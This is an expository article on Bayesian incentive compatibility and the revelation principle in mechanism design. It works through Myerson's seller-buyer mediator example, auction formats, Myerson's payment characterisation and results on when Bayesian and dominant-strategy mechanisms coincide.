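# Bayesian incentive compatibility and the revelation principle as the benchmark for nearly truthful allocation mechanisms

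## Private information, reports and mechanisms

An allocation mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's reports about themselves into a decision on who gets what and who pays what. Examples include auctions, voting rules and schemes for sharing the cost of a drainage system. Economists and game theorists call the study of such rules mechanism design. One of the field's central conditions is *Bayesian incentive compatibility*, which holds when every participant, not knowing the others' information, expects to do best by reporting honestly if the others do too. The condition is important because of the revelation principle, a theorem showing that any outcome people reach in equilibrium under some set of rules can also be reached under rules that make honesty an equilibrium. Many mechanisms only nearly satisfy the condition, and researchers use the exact version as the benchmark for judging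 them.

Such a condition is needed because participants have private information. Suppose a group of farmers must decide whether to build a common drainage system and how to split the bill, an example from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics. The system is worth building if its total benefit to the farmers exceeds its cost. But only each farmer knows what drainage is worth on their own land, and if a farmer's share of the bill rises with the benefit they state, they have an incentive to understate it. If enough farmers do so, the group rejects a system worth building. Paul Samuelson made the point about public goods in general in 1954: "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". Nobody else can verify a farmer's stated benefit, so nobody can punish a false one. d'Aspremont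 and Gérard-Varet start from this kind of distortion in their 1979 chapter *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*. Any incentive to be honest has to come from the allocation and payment rules.

### Types, priors and payoffs

A participant's *type* is their private information, usually how much each possible outcome is worth to them. Participant $i$'s type is $t_i$, and $t$ is the full list of types. The *prior*, $F$, is the probability distribution from which $t$ is drawn. In the standard model everyone, including the designer, knows $F$, and each participant then learns only their own $t_i$. Each participant uses Bayes' rule to work out from $F$ and $t_i$ how likely the others' types are. Because they all start from the same prior, they can disagree about the odds only if they have different private information. Brown University's *Bayesian Games* (2025) calls this a strong assumption.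 I agree, since a real designer usually has at best an estimate of $F$.

Types are *independent* when knowing your own type gives you no information about anyone else's. This assumption is also a convenience, and d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, who rely on it for several of their theorems, concede that it "appears rather restrictive".

A mechanism collects reports $r = (r_1, \dots, r_n)$ and applies two functions to them. The *allocation rule* $x(r)$ determines who gets what, possibly with some randomness, and the *payment rule* $p_i(r)$ determines what participant $i$ pays. The participant's *payoff* is value minus payment:

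$$u_i = v_i(x(r), t_i) - p_i(r)$$

The true type enters only through the value, and the reports enter only through the allocation and the payment. A false report can therefore change what a participant gets and pays, but not how much each outcome is worth to them. A negative payment is money received. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet instead define transfers as money received and add them, which changes only the sign. An extra dollar is also worth the same regardless of a participant's wealth or allocation, so participants are risk-neutral, meaning that they rank gambles by their average payoff.

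In a *direct mechanism*, a participant's only action is to report a type. Every other mechanism is *indirect*. A sealed-bid auction is direct if the permitted bids are exactly the values a bidder might have. Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) includes the Japanese and Dutch auctions among its indirect auctions. In a Japanese auction, the price rises in small steps, and at each step the auctioneer asks who is still interested, until one bidder or none remains. Bidders answer yes or no and never name a value. In a Dutch auction, which flower sellers in the Netherlands use, the price starts too high for anybody and falls at a known speed until someone claims the good. Participants in a direct mechanism can still report falsely, since a bidder in a sealed-bid auction may submit any permitted number.

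### A seller, a buyer and a mediator

A simple example from Roger Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), has one seller, one object and one potential buyer. Myerson took it from his 1991 textbook. The object is worth either 0 or 80 dollars to the seller and either 100 or 20 dollars to the buyer. The two valuations are independent, and each takes either value with probability one half, so the four combinations are equally likely.

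Myerson calls the type that would trade at more prices "weak" and the other type "strong". The words can be read as describing bargaining positions. A seller with value 0 is weak, because that seller prefers selling at any positive price to keeping the object, and a seller with value 80 is strong. A buyer with value 100 is weak, and a buyer with value 20 is strong.

Some price would benefit both traders unless both are strong, in which case the object is worth 80 to the seller and only 20 to the buyer. A mediator asks each trader, separately and in confidence, for their value, and then recommends either a trade at a stated price or no trade. The traders follow the recommendation as long as neither loses by it. The most obvious plan, which Myerson calls the split-the-difference plan, recommends a trade whenever the buyer's reported value exceeds the seller's, at a price halfway between the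 two.

| | Buyer reports 20 (strong) | Buyer reports 100 (weak) |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller reports 80 (strong)** | no trade | trade at 90 |
| **Seller reports 0 (weak)** | trade at 10 | trade at 50 |

If both traders report honestly, the object changes hands in three cases out of four. The surplus from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's. The price doesn't affect it, since one trader pays what the other receives. Two weak traders create a surplus of 100, a weak and a strong trader create 20 whichever of them is the seller, and two strong traders create nothing. The expected surplus is therefore (100 + 20 + 20 + 0)/4 = 35. No plan could yield a higher expected surplus, because under honest reports this one always leaves the object with whoever values it most. But the mediator sees only the reports, and a seller with value 0 can report 80.

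### Three stages and an equilibrium

A trader's assessment of the plan depends on how much they know. *Ex ante*, before anyone knows their type, each trader expects half of the 35, or 17.5, from honest play. At the *interim* stage, each trader knows their own type but not the other's. A weak seller expects 30, from an even chance of selling at 10 or at 50. A strong seller expects only 5, from an even chance of getting 90 for something worth 80 or of not selling. *Ex post*, once both types are known, the weak seller has made either 10 or 50 and the strong seller either 10 or nothing.

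Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared six concepts of efficiency that differ in the stage at which welfare is evaluated and in whether incentive constraints are taken into account. The choice matters because a plan that maximises the traders' ex ante payoffs may offer little to a seller who already knows they are strong. The interim stage is the natural one for questions of honesty, because people decide what to report when they know their own type and can only guess at other people's types.

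A *strategy* is a rule that assigns an action to each type a participant might have. Leaving randomisation aside, the seller in the example has four strategies: report the truth, always report 80, always report 0, or always report the false value. A *Bayesian equilibrium* (also Bayes–Nash equilibrium) is a list of strategies, one per participant, under which no type of any participant can raise its interim expected payoff by acting differently while the other participants keep to their strategies. A weaker condition requires only that no participant can raise their ex ante payoff by switching strategy. The two conditions are equivalent when there are finitely many types and each has positive probability, because a strategy sets each type's action separately, so a change that helped one type and left the others alone would also raise the average.

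A direct mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if it is a Bayesian equilibrium for everyone to report truthfully.

### From Hayek to the revelation principle

These ideas grew out of a dispute among economists in the 1930s over whether a socialist planner could do as well as a market. As Myerson recounts, the price theory of the day could not settle it, because proving that free markets allocate goods efficiently does not prove that a command economy cannot. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, shifted the argument to information. Hayek wrote that the knowledge needed for an efficient plan exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. A shipper, for example, knows which vessels are sailing half empty, but no statistical office does. Prices spread some of this knowledge. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises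 and users economise without needing to know whether tin has a new use or a source of supply has disappeared.

In 1960 Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule specified in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. Early work in this framework focused on how much communication and computation a mechanism requires. It left out incentives, including whether participants would want to share what they know and do so truthfully. In 1972 Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility and proved a theorem about standard exchange economies. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences restates it, no mechanism can guarantee *Pareto-optimal* outcomes if honesty must be each participant's best choice whatever the others do and nobody may lose by taking part. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if there is no way to make somebody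 better off without making somebody else worse off.

*Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) similarly shows that in any nontrivial voting system without chance, a voter can sometimes gain by misstating their preferences. This follows from a broader theorem about game forms, which are games with the payoffs left unspecified. Only a trivial game form gives every player a *dominant* strategy, one that is best whatever the others do, for all possible payoffs. Negative results like these pushed researchers towards a weaker requirement, that honesty be best on average given what a participant believes about the others.

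If two competing firms do not know each other's costs, each has to guess the other's costs, then guess what the other has guessed about its own, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this regress by starting the game with a lottery. Chance draws a type for every player from a distribution they all know, and each player sees only part of the result. The players' uncertainty is then about a chance move, which game theorists already knew how to handle, and Nash equilibrium still applies.

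In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found payments that make honesty a dominant strategy in decisions about public goods, but the money raised generally fails to match the cost of the project. Soon afterwards, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet showed that the budget can balance if honesty need only be a Bayesian equilibrium, meaning that it is each participant's best choice on average when the others are honest. However, some types would rather not take part, so the scheme works only where participation is compulsory.

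Several people independently arrived at the revelation principle at about the same time by combining Hurwicz's mechanisms with Harsanyi's games. Gibbard had already given a first version. Myerson credits Bengt Holmstrom in 1977, Robert Rosenthal in 1978, Partha Dasgupta, Peter Hammond and Eric Maskin in 1979, and Milton Harris and Robert Townsend in 1981. Myerson's own contribution appeared in *Econometrica* in January 1979, but he had already set it out in a July 1977 discussion paper, *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem* (Myerson 1977).

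### How mechanisms end up nearly truthful

A designer can aim for exact incentive compatibility and still miss. Sometimes rounding is to blame. To compute a good rule for selling an object, designers often replace a continuous range of values with a grid, say 0, 10, 20 and so on, and impose the honesty condition on the grid types alone. A buyer whose true value is 37 then has to pass for a 40. Suppose a report of $g$ wins the object with probability $q(g)$ at an expected payment of $p(g)$. Honesty for a true 40 means

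$$40\,q(40) - p(40) \ge 40\,q(g) - p(g) \quad \text{for every grid value } g.$$

Replacing 40 with 37 lowers the left side by $3q(40)$ and the right side by $3q(g)$. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the inequality can fail by at most 3, so this buyer can gain at most 3 by reporting some other grid value. This assumes that the other participants' rounded reports follow the distribution the designer used in the computation. A finer grid makes the bound smaller but the computation longer.

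Approximate optimisation can also leave participants with something to gain from lying. A Clarke–Groves mechanism picks the option with the highest total reported value. Its payments leave each participant with the sum of the others' reported values and their own true value, minus an amount their own report cannot affect. Participants therefore want this sum to be as large as possible, and reporting honestly lets the mechanism maximise it. With many goods and bidders, finding the exact maximum can take too long, so the operator may settle for an option that falls short of it by up to some amount $\alpha$. An honest participant then gets within $\alpha$ of the best attainable total, and a liar can at most reach it, so the gain from lying is at most $\alpha$ but need not be zero.

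In large markets, truthful reporting can be slightly suboptimal even without computational errors. A buyer who understates their demand in a market with a single price may push that price down a little and pay less for every unit they still buy. This can be worthwhile when there are ten traders, but with ten thousand the effect on the price is usually tiny, though some of it may remain at any finite size.

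The gains from lying are harder to bound when a computer learns the mechanism from data. An engineer can train a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters, to turn bids into allocations and payments, rewarding it for revenue and penalising it for any gains from lying found in a sample of types. Training reduces those gains, but rarely to exactly zero, and there is usually no short inequality, like the two above, that limits what a type outside the sample could gain. Someone has to search for profitable lies and estimate how much a type could gain from them.

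## Checking whether truthful reporting is an equilibrium

Anyone who has a mechanism's rules and the prior can check Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC), because the definition amounts to a list of inequalities. Write $t_{-i}$ for the types of everyone except participant $i$. A direct mechanism is BIC if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[v_i(x(t_i,t_{-i}),t_i)-p_i(t_i,t_{-i})\,\big|\,t_i\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[v_i(x(r_i,t_{-i}),t_i)-p_i(r_i,t_{-i})\,\big|\,t_i\big]$$

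for every participant $i$, every true type $t_i$ and every false report $r_i$. The left side is what type $t_i$ expects from honesty, and the right side is what the same type expects from reporting $r_i$. On both sides the others report honestly, and both expectations are conditional on $t_i$, since people who lie to a mechanism don't thereby change their own beliefs. A single failure, for one type and one lie, means that the mechanism is not BIC.

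### Averaging, then comparing

With independent types, every type of a participant has the same beliefs about the others, so each report needs only one round of averaging. For a single object worth $t_i$ to participant $i$, let $Q_i(r_i)$ be the interim chance of winning and $P_i(r_i)$ the interim expected payment from reporting $r_i$, both averaged over the others' types. Type $t_i$ then expects $t_iQ_i(r_i)-P_i(r_i)$ from reporting $r_i$, and truthful reporting is an equilibrium if no type of any participant expects more from a false report than from the true one. This means checking $k(k-1)$ inequalities for a participant with $k$ possible types. If types are correlated, the averages must be recomputed for each true type, because different types have different beliefs about the others.

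In the split-the-difference plan, a weak seller expects a payoff of 30 from reporting honestly and a strong seller expects 5, as before. The table adds what each would expect from lying. The seller's payoff is the expected payment minus the object's value to the seller times the probability of selling it.

| Seller's report | Chance of sale | Expected receipts | Payoff if the true value is 0 | Payoff if the true value is 80 |
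|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 30 | −50 |
| 80 | 1/2 | 45 | 45 | 5 |

A weak seller expects 30 from honesty and 45 from claiming to be strong, so the plan is not BIC. By lying, the seller loses a sale at 10 when the buyer is strong but raises the price from 50 to 90 when the buyer is weak. Each case occurs half the time, so the average gain from lying is 15. Approximate versions of BIC limit this kind of gain. By symmetry, a weak buyer also expects 30 from honesty and 45 from claiming to be strong.

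Strong types have no reason to lie. A seller with value 80 who claims 0 has to sell at 10 or 50 and expects to lose 50, while reporting 80 would earn 5. If the seller could refuse the recommended trade, the lie would earn nothing, which is still less than 5.

### A shortcut when the type is a single number

Comparing every pair of types becomes tedious with many types and impossible with a continuum. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, replaced the comparisons with two conditions that apply when a type is just the value of winning. The derivation needs only the inequalities for two types, $s$ and $t$, with $s<t$. Drop the subscript $i$ and write $U(t)=tQ(t)-P(t)$ for the payoff of an honest type $t$. If $t$ reports $s$, it gets the same chance of winning and makes the same payment as an honest $s$, but values each win by $t-s$ more. So its payoff is $U(s)+(t-s)Q(s)$. For neither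 type to gain by posing as the other,

$$U(t)\ge U(s)+(t-s)Q(s)\qquad\text{and}\qquad U(s)\ge U(t)-(t-s)Q(t).$$

Together these say

$$(t-s)\,Q(s)\;\le\;U(t)-U(s)\;\le\;(t-s)\,Q(t).$$

Comparing the two ends shows that $Q(s)\le Q(t)$, so the interim chance of winning cannot fall as the reported value rises. The middle term yields the payments. Divide by $t-s$ and let the two types move together, and the slope of $U$ at $t$ has to equal $Q(t)$ (except possibly where $Q$ jumps). Adding up these slopes from the lowest type $a$ gives $U(t)=U(a)+\int_a^t Q(z)\,dz$, and substituting $U(t)=tQ(t)-P(t)$ gives the payment formula:

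$$P(t)=t\,Q(t)-\int_a^t Q(z)\,dz-U(a).$$

The first term is the most that type $t$ would pay for its chance of winning. The integral is what the type keeps so that it does not gain by reporting a lower type. Once the allocation rule is fixed, the designer can choose only the constant $U(a)$, the lowest type's payoff.

Conversely, if $Q$ never falls and payments follow the formula, then $U(t)-U(s)$ is the area under $Q$ between $s$ and $t$. This area is at least $(t-s)Q(s)$ and at most $(t-s)Q(t)$, which gives the two honesty inequalities. So the two conditions hold exactly when the mechanism is BIC. For sellers the signs flip. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983), the chance of selling must not rise with the seller's own value, and the seller's payoff falls with that value at a rate equal to the chance of selling.

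With finitely many types $t_1<t_2<\dots$, it is enough to check neighbours. Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues (2013), in *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, state the payment condition in this form:

$$\big(Q(t_k)-Q(t_{k-1})\big)\,t_{k-1}\;\le\;P(t_k)-P(t_{k-1})\;\le\;\big(Q(t_k)-Q(t_{k-1})\big)\,t_k .$$

Reporting one step higher buys some extra chance of winning. For truthful reporting to be an equilibrium, the price per unit of that chance must lie between the values of the two neighbouring types. Each step up to a participant's own type then costs at most what they think winning is worth, per unit of chance, and each step beyond it costs at least that much. So no misreport is profitable, even one several steps away. The bounds leave some freedom in the payments, which disappears as the grid of types gets finer.

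Under the split-the-difference plan's price list, a buyer who reports 20 trades half the time and expects to pay 5, while a buyer who reports 100 always trades and expects to pay 70. The chance of trade rises with the report, as it should, but the increase from one half to certainty costs 65. Truthful reporting requires it to cost between 10 (half of 20) and 50 (half of 100). The problem is therefore the prices, not the allocation. Different payments could make both traders honest with exactly the same trades, although the buyer's payments might then not cover what the seller has to receive.

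A rule from lecture notes by Ohio State University passes the test. Two people each own half of an asset, and each values the whole at a number drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Both report their values, and the one with the higher report $r$ buys the other's half for $r/3$. Someone with value $v$ who reports $r$ against an honest partner wins with probability $r$ and expects

$$r\left(v-\frac{r}{3}\right)+\int_r^1\frac{z}{3}\,dz=\frac16+rv-\frac{r^2}{2},$$

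which is largest at $r=v$. The shortcut agrees: the chance of winning is $Q(v)=v$, which rises, and the honest payoff $\frac16+\frac{v^2}{2}$ has slope $v$. Here nobody knows in advance whether they will be the buyer or the seller, so the temptation to understate as a buyer offsets the temptation to overstate as a seller.

When a type consists of several numbers, such as separate values for two different goods, the checker has to go back to comparing pairs of types. Gershkov and colleagues point out that a chance of winning that rises with the report is no longer sufficient, because participants can misreport several of the numbers at once.

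### Honest on average or honest in every case

*Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility* (DSIC) removes the averaging. It requires

$$v_i(x(t_i,r_{-i}),t_i)-p_i(t_i,r_{-i})\;\ge\;v_i(x(r_i,r_{-i}),t_i)-p_i(r_i,r_{-i})$$

for every participant, true type and false report, and also for every list $r_{-i}$ of reports that the others might send. No prior appears in it.

The standard example is the second-price (Vickrey) auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Chung and Ely (2019) state in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions* that bidding one's value is a dominant strategy. Suppose the object is worth 80 to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is 60, bidding 80 wins and earns 20. Any other winning bid also earns 20, and a bid below 60 earns nothing. If the highest rival bid is 95, bidding 80 loses and earns nothing, while outbidding the rival means paying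 95 for something worth 80. A bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price they pay, so no belief about the rivals could make a different bid better.

Brown University's *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (2020) explains that Myerson's shortcut also applies when the others' reports are held fixed. For every list of the others' reports, a participant's chance of winning must not fall as their own report rises, and their payment must follow the formula. If the highest rival bid is 60, the chance of winning jumps from 0 to 1 at 60, so a bidder who reports 80 pays $80-(80-60)=60$, the second price.

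BIC assumes that participants know the prior, average over it correctly and expect the others to be honest, while DSIC assumes none of this. Bachrach, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms*, say the main attraction of dominant-strategy auctions is that the seller can predict the bids without knowing what bidders believe. Averaging the DSIC inequality over any prior gives the BIC inequality, so a DSIC mechanism is BIC whatever the prior. Conversely, a mechanism that is BIC for every possible prior is DSIC, because a prior could put all its weight on a single list of types. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet make the related point that, when participants know nothing about each other's types, honesty is a dominant strategy if it is an equilibrium whatever the types turn out to be.

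A trading plan from Myerson's Nobel lecture illustrates the difference and, unlike split-the-difference, is BIC. Two weak traders still trade at 50. If exactly one trader is weak, the mediator recommends a trade with probability 5/6, at a price of 20 when the buyer is strong and 80 when the seller is strong. An honest weak seller expects $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac56\cdot 20+\tfrac12\cdot 50=33.33$, and one who claims to be strong expects $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac56\cdot 80=33.33$. The plan satisfies BIC despite this tie because BIC requires only that lying be no better than honesty.

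Myerson adds in a footnote that this depends on the traders speaking to the mediator separately. If a weak seller learns that the buyer has reported 100, honesty earns 50 and claiming to be strong earns $\tfrac56\cdot 80=66.67$, so the seller lies. If the buyer has reported 20, honesty earns 16.67 and lying earns nothing. The gain of 16.67 from lying in the first case offsets the loss of 16.67 in the second only if the seller cannot tell which case has occurred. The plan is therefore BIC but not DSIC, and the mediator must keep the reports confidential. A wrong prior can also give the seller a reason to lie. If buyers were weak with probability 0.6, a weak seller would expect 40 from lying and 36.67 from honesty. In a second-price auction, by contrast, a bidder could read every rival bid beforehand and still have no reason to lie.

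### When the two conditions allow the same payoffs

In one important class of problems, a designer gives up little by requiring DSIC rather than the weaker BIC. Manelli and Vincent (2010), in *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation in the Independent Private Values Model*, proved that when bidders' private values are independent, every BIC mechanism has a DSIC counterpart with the same interim chances of trade and interim expected payments. Gershkov and colleagues extended the result from auctions to collective decisions in general, assuming that each type is a single number, that types are independent and private, and that payoffs are linear in the type. Under these assumptions, every BIC mechanism has a DSIC counterpart that gives every type the same interim payoff and produces the same expected surplus.

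They illustrate the idea with two bidders who are each equally likely to have a low or a high value. Each bidder wins with probability 1/2 when their types match and 1/4 when they differ, and otherwise the seller keeps the object. Both types have an interim chance of 3/8. Because this chance does not fall when a bidder reports high instead of low, suitable payments make the rule BIC. But against a low rival, reporting high instead of low cuts the chance from 1/2 to 1/4, so no payments can make the rule DSIC. Giving each bidder a chance of 3/8 in all four cases removes this drop and leaves the interim chances unchanged.

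The general proof works in much the same way. Among all allocation rules with the same interim chances, Gershkov and colleagues pick the one with the smallest expected sum of squares. If raising a participant's report lowered their chance for some reports by the others, it would have to raise their chance for different reports by the others, because their average chance does not fall. Shifting a little probability between these cases would keep the averages the same and reduce the expected sum of squares, so under the minimising rule a participant's chance never falls as their report rises.

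The DSIC counterpart preserves only averages, which can matter in practice. The payment bounds directly yield a DSIC version of Myerson's 5/6 plan with the same trades and the same interim payoffs. The amounts below are expected payments, which already include the 5/6 chance of trade.

| | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Left with the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 33.33 | 66.67 | −33.33 |
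| Only the buyer weak | 83.33 | 66.67 | 16.67 |
| Only the seller weak | 16.67 | 0 | 16.67 |
| Both strong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither trader could now gain by lying, even after seeing the other's report. The mediator breaks even on average but has to put in 33.33 whenever both traders are weak. Any other DSIC payments that keep these trades and interim payoffs also require the mediator to put in money in some case. A mediator with no money of their own therefore cannot use the equivalence here. The confidential BIC plan needs no outside money because everything the buyer pays goes to the seller.

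The repaired auction also relies on chance, since it gives each bidder a 3/8 chance of winning an indivisible object. Chance is needed in other settings too. For decisions with two participants and two alternatives, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications*, showed that a deterministic DSIC mechanism can match a BIC mechanism's interim payoffs only if the two mechanisms already coincide case by case. *Deterministic implementation in single-item auctions* (2025) likewise finds that DSIC auctions without randomisation cannot produce all the interim chances of winning that BIC auctions can.

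Equivalence also breaks down when one number cannot describe a type. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Wherefore BIC = DIC?*, proved that, with finitely many types and prizes, it holds in every environment with independent types if and only if type $t$'s value for prize $x$ has the form

$$u(t,x)=M(t)f(x)+m(t)+g(x).$$

All differences in how types rank the prizes must then come from the single number $M(t)$. Equivalence between BIC and DSIC can fail only with at least three types and three prizes. In Whitmeyer's smallest counterexample, a BIC mechanism produces an expected surplus of 2/3, and no DSIC mechanism with the same interim payoffs produces more than 5/9. The loss from requiring DSIC can also be tiny. In a two-unit auction studied by Gershkov and colleagues, where bidders value the first and second units differently, the best BIC revenue is 191/45 and the best DSIC revenue is 190/45.

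Correlated types open a different gap, because a designer can use one participant's report as evidence about another's. In an example from Myerson's 1981 paper, two bidders each value an object at 10 or 100. Both are low with probability 1/3, both are high with probability 1/3, and they differ with probability 1/3. The seller charges the winner their full reported value, which would normally tempt a high bidder to claim 10. To prevent this, the seller requires anyone who reports 10 to accept a bet that pays them 15 if the rival also reports 10 and charges them 30 if the rival reports 100. A low bidder faces a low rival with probability 2/3, so the bet is worth zero on average. A high bidder faces a low rival with probability only 1/3, so the bet loses 15 on average. A high bidder who claims 10 also has a 1/6 chance of buying the object for 90 less than it is worth to them, an expected gain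 of 15 that exactly offsets the loss from the bet. The auction is therefore BIC, and the seller's expected revenue is 70, the expected value of the object to the bidder who values it most.

A DSIC auction in which no bidder ever ends up worse off can collect at most 66.67 here, by selling only to high bidders at 100. Part of that gap comes from the participation requirement. If bidders may lose in some cases so long as they expect to break even, a DSIC auction with similar bets also reaches 70. But Gershkov and colleagues cite an example by Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean in which a BIC auction takes the whole surplus and no DSIC auction can.

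Such bets work only if the seller knows exactly how the bidders' values are correlated. Bachrach and colleagues considered a seller who knows only the average of the highest value. They judged each auction by the lowest expected revenue it could produce given that knowledge. By this measure, a second-price auction with a randomly drawn minimum price, which is DSIC, does as well as any mechanism can.

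## Turning any mechanism into an equivalent truthful one

The split-the-difference plan would yield a surplus of 35 if traders reported honestly, but it is not BIC. Weak traders will at least sometimes claim to be strong, and some worthwhile trades will fall through. But by the revelation principle, if the traders' lies form an equilibrium, some other plan produces the same trades at the same average prices from honest reports. A mediator looking for a better plan can therefore consider only BIC plans.

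### Statement and proof

For any Bayesian equilibrium of any mechanism, direct or indirect, there is a direct BIC mechanism that, under honest reports, gives every combination of types the same allocation and payments as the equilibrium does. If the rules or strategies involve chance, the allocations and payments occur with the same probabilities in both.

The proof builds the new mechanism out of the old one. In the old mechanism, participant $i$ sends a message $m_i$, which could be a bid, a vote or a complete plan for a long negotiation. The rules turn the list of messages $m$ into an allocation $\hat x(m)$ and payments $\hat p_i(m)$. In equilibrium, type $t_i$ sends the message $s_i(t_i)$. Let $W_i(m_i;t_i)$ be the payoff that type $t_i$ expects from sending $m_i$ while everyone else follows their equilibrium strategy. Then

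$$W_i(s_i(t_i);t_i)\;\ge\;W_i(m_i;t_i)\qquad\text{for every } i,\ t_i \text{ and } m_i.$$

In the new mechanism, participants report types. The operator looks up the message that each reported type would have sent and applies the old rules to those messages:

$$x(r)=\hat x(s_1(r_1),\dots,s_n(r_n)),\qquad p_i(r)=\hat p_i(s_1(r_1),\dots,s_n(r_n)).$$

badger (2014), in *Incentive compatibility and the Revelation Principle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the designer as playing "in proxy" for the participants.

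Suppose that type $t_i$ reports $r_i$ while the others are honest. The operator sends $s_i(r_i)$ for this participant and sends the others' old equilibrium messages for them. The participant therefore earns $W_i(s_i(r_i);t_i)$ by lying and $W_i(s_i(t_i);t_i)$ by being honest. The equilibrium inequality covers every message $m_i$, including $s_i(r_i)$, so lying cannot earn more, and the new mechanism is BIC. Myerson observes that in equilibrium "nobody can gain by lying to himself", and lying to the operator only makes a participant's own proxy play the wrong strategy.

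If an agent's strategy is random, the operator draws the agent's message with the probabilities that strategy specifies. The argument does not depend on money, risk neutrality or independent types, so it also applies to voting and correlated values.

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, so bidders don't bid their true values. With two bidders whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for each to bid half their value. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) presents the truthful version as a pact in which the bidder promises to reveal their valuation and the auctioneer promises to bid for them as they would have bid in equilibrium. The higher report wins, and the winner pays half of it. A bidder with value $v$ who reports $r$ wins with probability $r$ and has an expected payoff of $r(v-r/2)$, which is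 largest at $r=v$. With a value of 0.8, reporting truthfully gives an expected payoff of 0.32. Reporting 0.6 gives 0.30, the same as bidding 0.3 in the original auction.

The same construction works for dominant strategies. Brown University's notes use an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays twice the second-highest bid, so bidding half one's value is a dominant strategy. If bidders instead report their values and the operator halves them before running the auction, the winner pays the second-highest value. The truthful version is therefore the ordinary second-price auction.

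*Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2024), a paper on blockchain fees, states the principle for interim quantities: the truthful mechanism gives each type the same interim chance of winning and the same interim payment as the original equilibrium. Myerson's payment formula therefore applies to any equilibrium of any mechanism in which a type is one number, even if participants don't report values. In the first-price auction, suppose the bidder with the higher value wins. Then $Q(v)=v$, and if a bidder with value 0 expects a payoff of 0, the formula gives $P(v)=v^2-v^2/2=v^2/2$. Bidders pay only when they win, which happens with probability $v$, so the bid must be $v/2$. The expected payment in a second-price auction is also $v^2/2$, since a winner with value $v$ pays $v/2$ on average.

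### What the operator must know and promise

To build the proxies, the operator needs the strategies $s_i$, which usually depend on the prior and on the number of participants. In a first-price auction with $n$ bidders and uniform values, the equilibrium bid is $(n-1)/n$ times the value. If the operator expects three bidders and only two turn up, the winner pays two thirds of their report instead of half. A bidder with value $v$ then does best to report $3v/4$, which raises their expected payoff from $v^2/3$ to $3v^2/8$. The gain is at most $1/24$, so the mistake about the number of bidders makes the mechanism nearly truthful instead of exactly truthful. Proxies built from dominant strategies avoid this problem because those strategies do not depend on the prior.

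The operator must also keep to the announced rules. In the original plan, a weak seller who claims to be strong never reveals the value 0 to anyone. In the truthful version, the mediator learns it and could use it to recommend a price of 1. Participants who expect this have a reason to lie that the proof does not account for. badger lists distrust of the operator, privacy, and types too complex to communicate among the reasons for not using direct mechanisms in practice, and suggests that cryptography could help with commitment and privacy.

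A less obvious assumption is that every type can send every message. The equilibrium inequality compares $s_i(t_i)$ only with messages that type $t_i$ could have sent. Suppose that a strong seller has a written offer of 80 from a dealer and a weak seller does not. A mediator proposes a price of 90 if the seller shows the offer and 10 otherwise, and the buyer accepts or refuses. A weak seller always sells at 10. If the mediator accepted claims without proof, a weak seller could claim to have the offer and would have an even chance of selling at 90, for an expected revenue of 45. The simulated mechanism is therefore truthful only if it also asks for the document.

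The principle also takes the equilibrium as given. In *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, Whitmeyer (2026) proved that the principle holds in all environments only if the designer judges each mechanism by its best equilibrium.

### The equilibria of the split-the-difference plan

Suppose the buyer reports 100 with probability $h$. Under the split-the-difference plan, a weak seller expects $10(1-h)+50h=10+40h$ from being honest and $90h$ from claiming 80. The two are equal at $h=0.2$. If $h$ were higher, every weak seller would lie, and if it were lower, none would. A buyer is weak half the time, so $h=0.2$ requires weak buyers to be honest with probability 0.4 and lie with probability 0.6. By the same reasoning, weak sellers must lie with probability 0.6 to keep weak buyers indifferent.

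In this equilibrium a weak trader expects 18 whether or not they lie. A strong trader gains 10 when the other trader admits to being weak, which happens with probability 0.2, and so expects 2. Each trader therefore expects 10 ex ante, and the total surplus is 20.

In another equilibrium, the seller always claims 80 and the buyer is honest. Against an honest buyer, a weak seller expects to earn 45 by claiming 80 and 30 by being honest. Against a seller who always claims 80, a weak buyer earns 10 by being honest and buying at 90, and nothing by claiming to be strong. The outcome is the same as with a fixed price of 90 that only weak buyers accept. The buyer is weak half the time, and trade then yields a surplus of 100 or 20, depending on the seller, so the expected surplus is 30. In a third, mirror-image equilibrium, the buyer always claims 20, the seller is honest and the price is 10.

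The proof turns each equilibrium into a truthful plan. For the equilibrium in which weak traders sometimes lie, the mediator collects honest reports and then replaces each weak report with a strong one with probability 0.6. If both traders are weak, the mediator leaves both reports unchanged with probability 0.16, and they trade at 50. With probability 0.24 the mediator replaces only the buyer's report and they trade at 10, and with probability 0.24 it replaces only the seller's and they trade at 90. With probability 0.36 it replaces both and they don't trade. Two weak traders therefore trade with probability 0.64 at an average price of 50.

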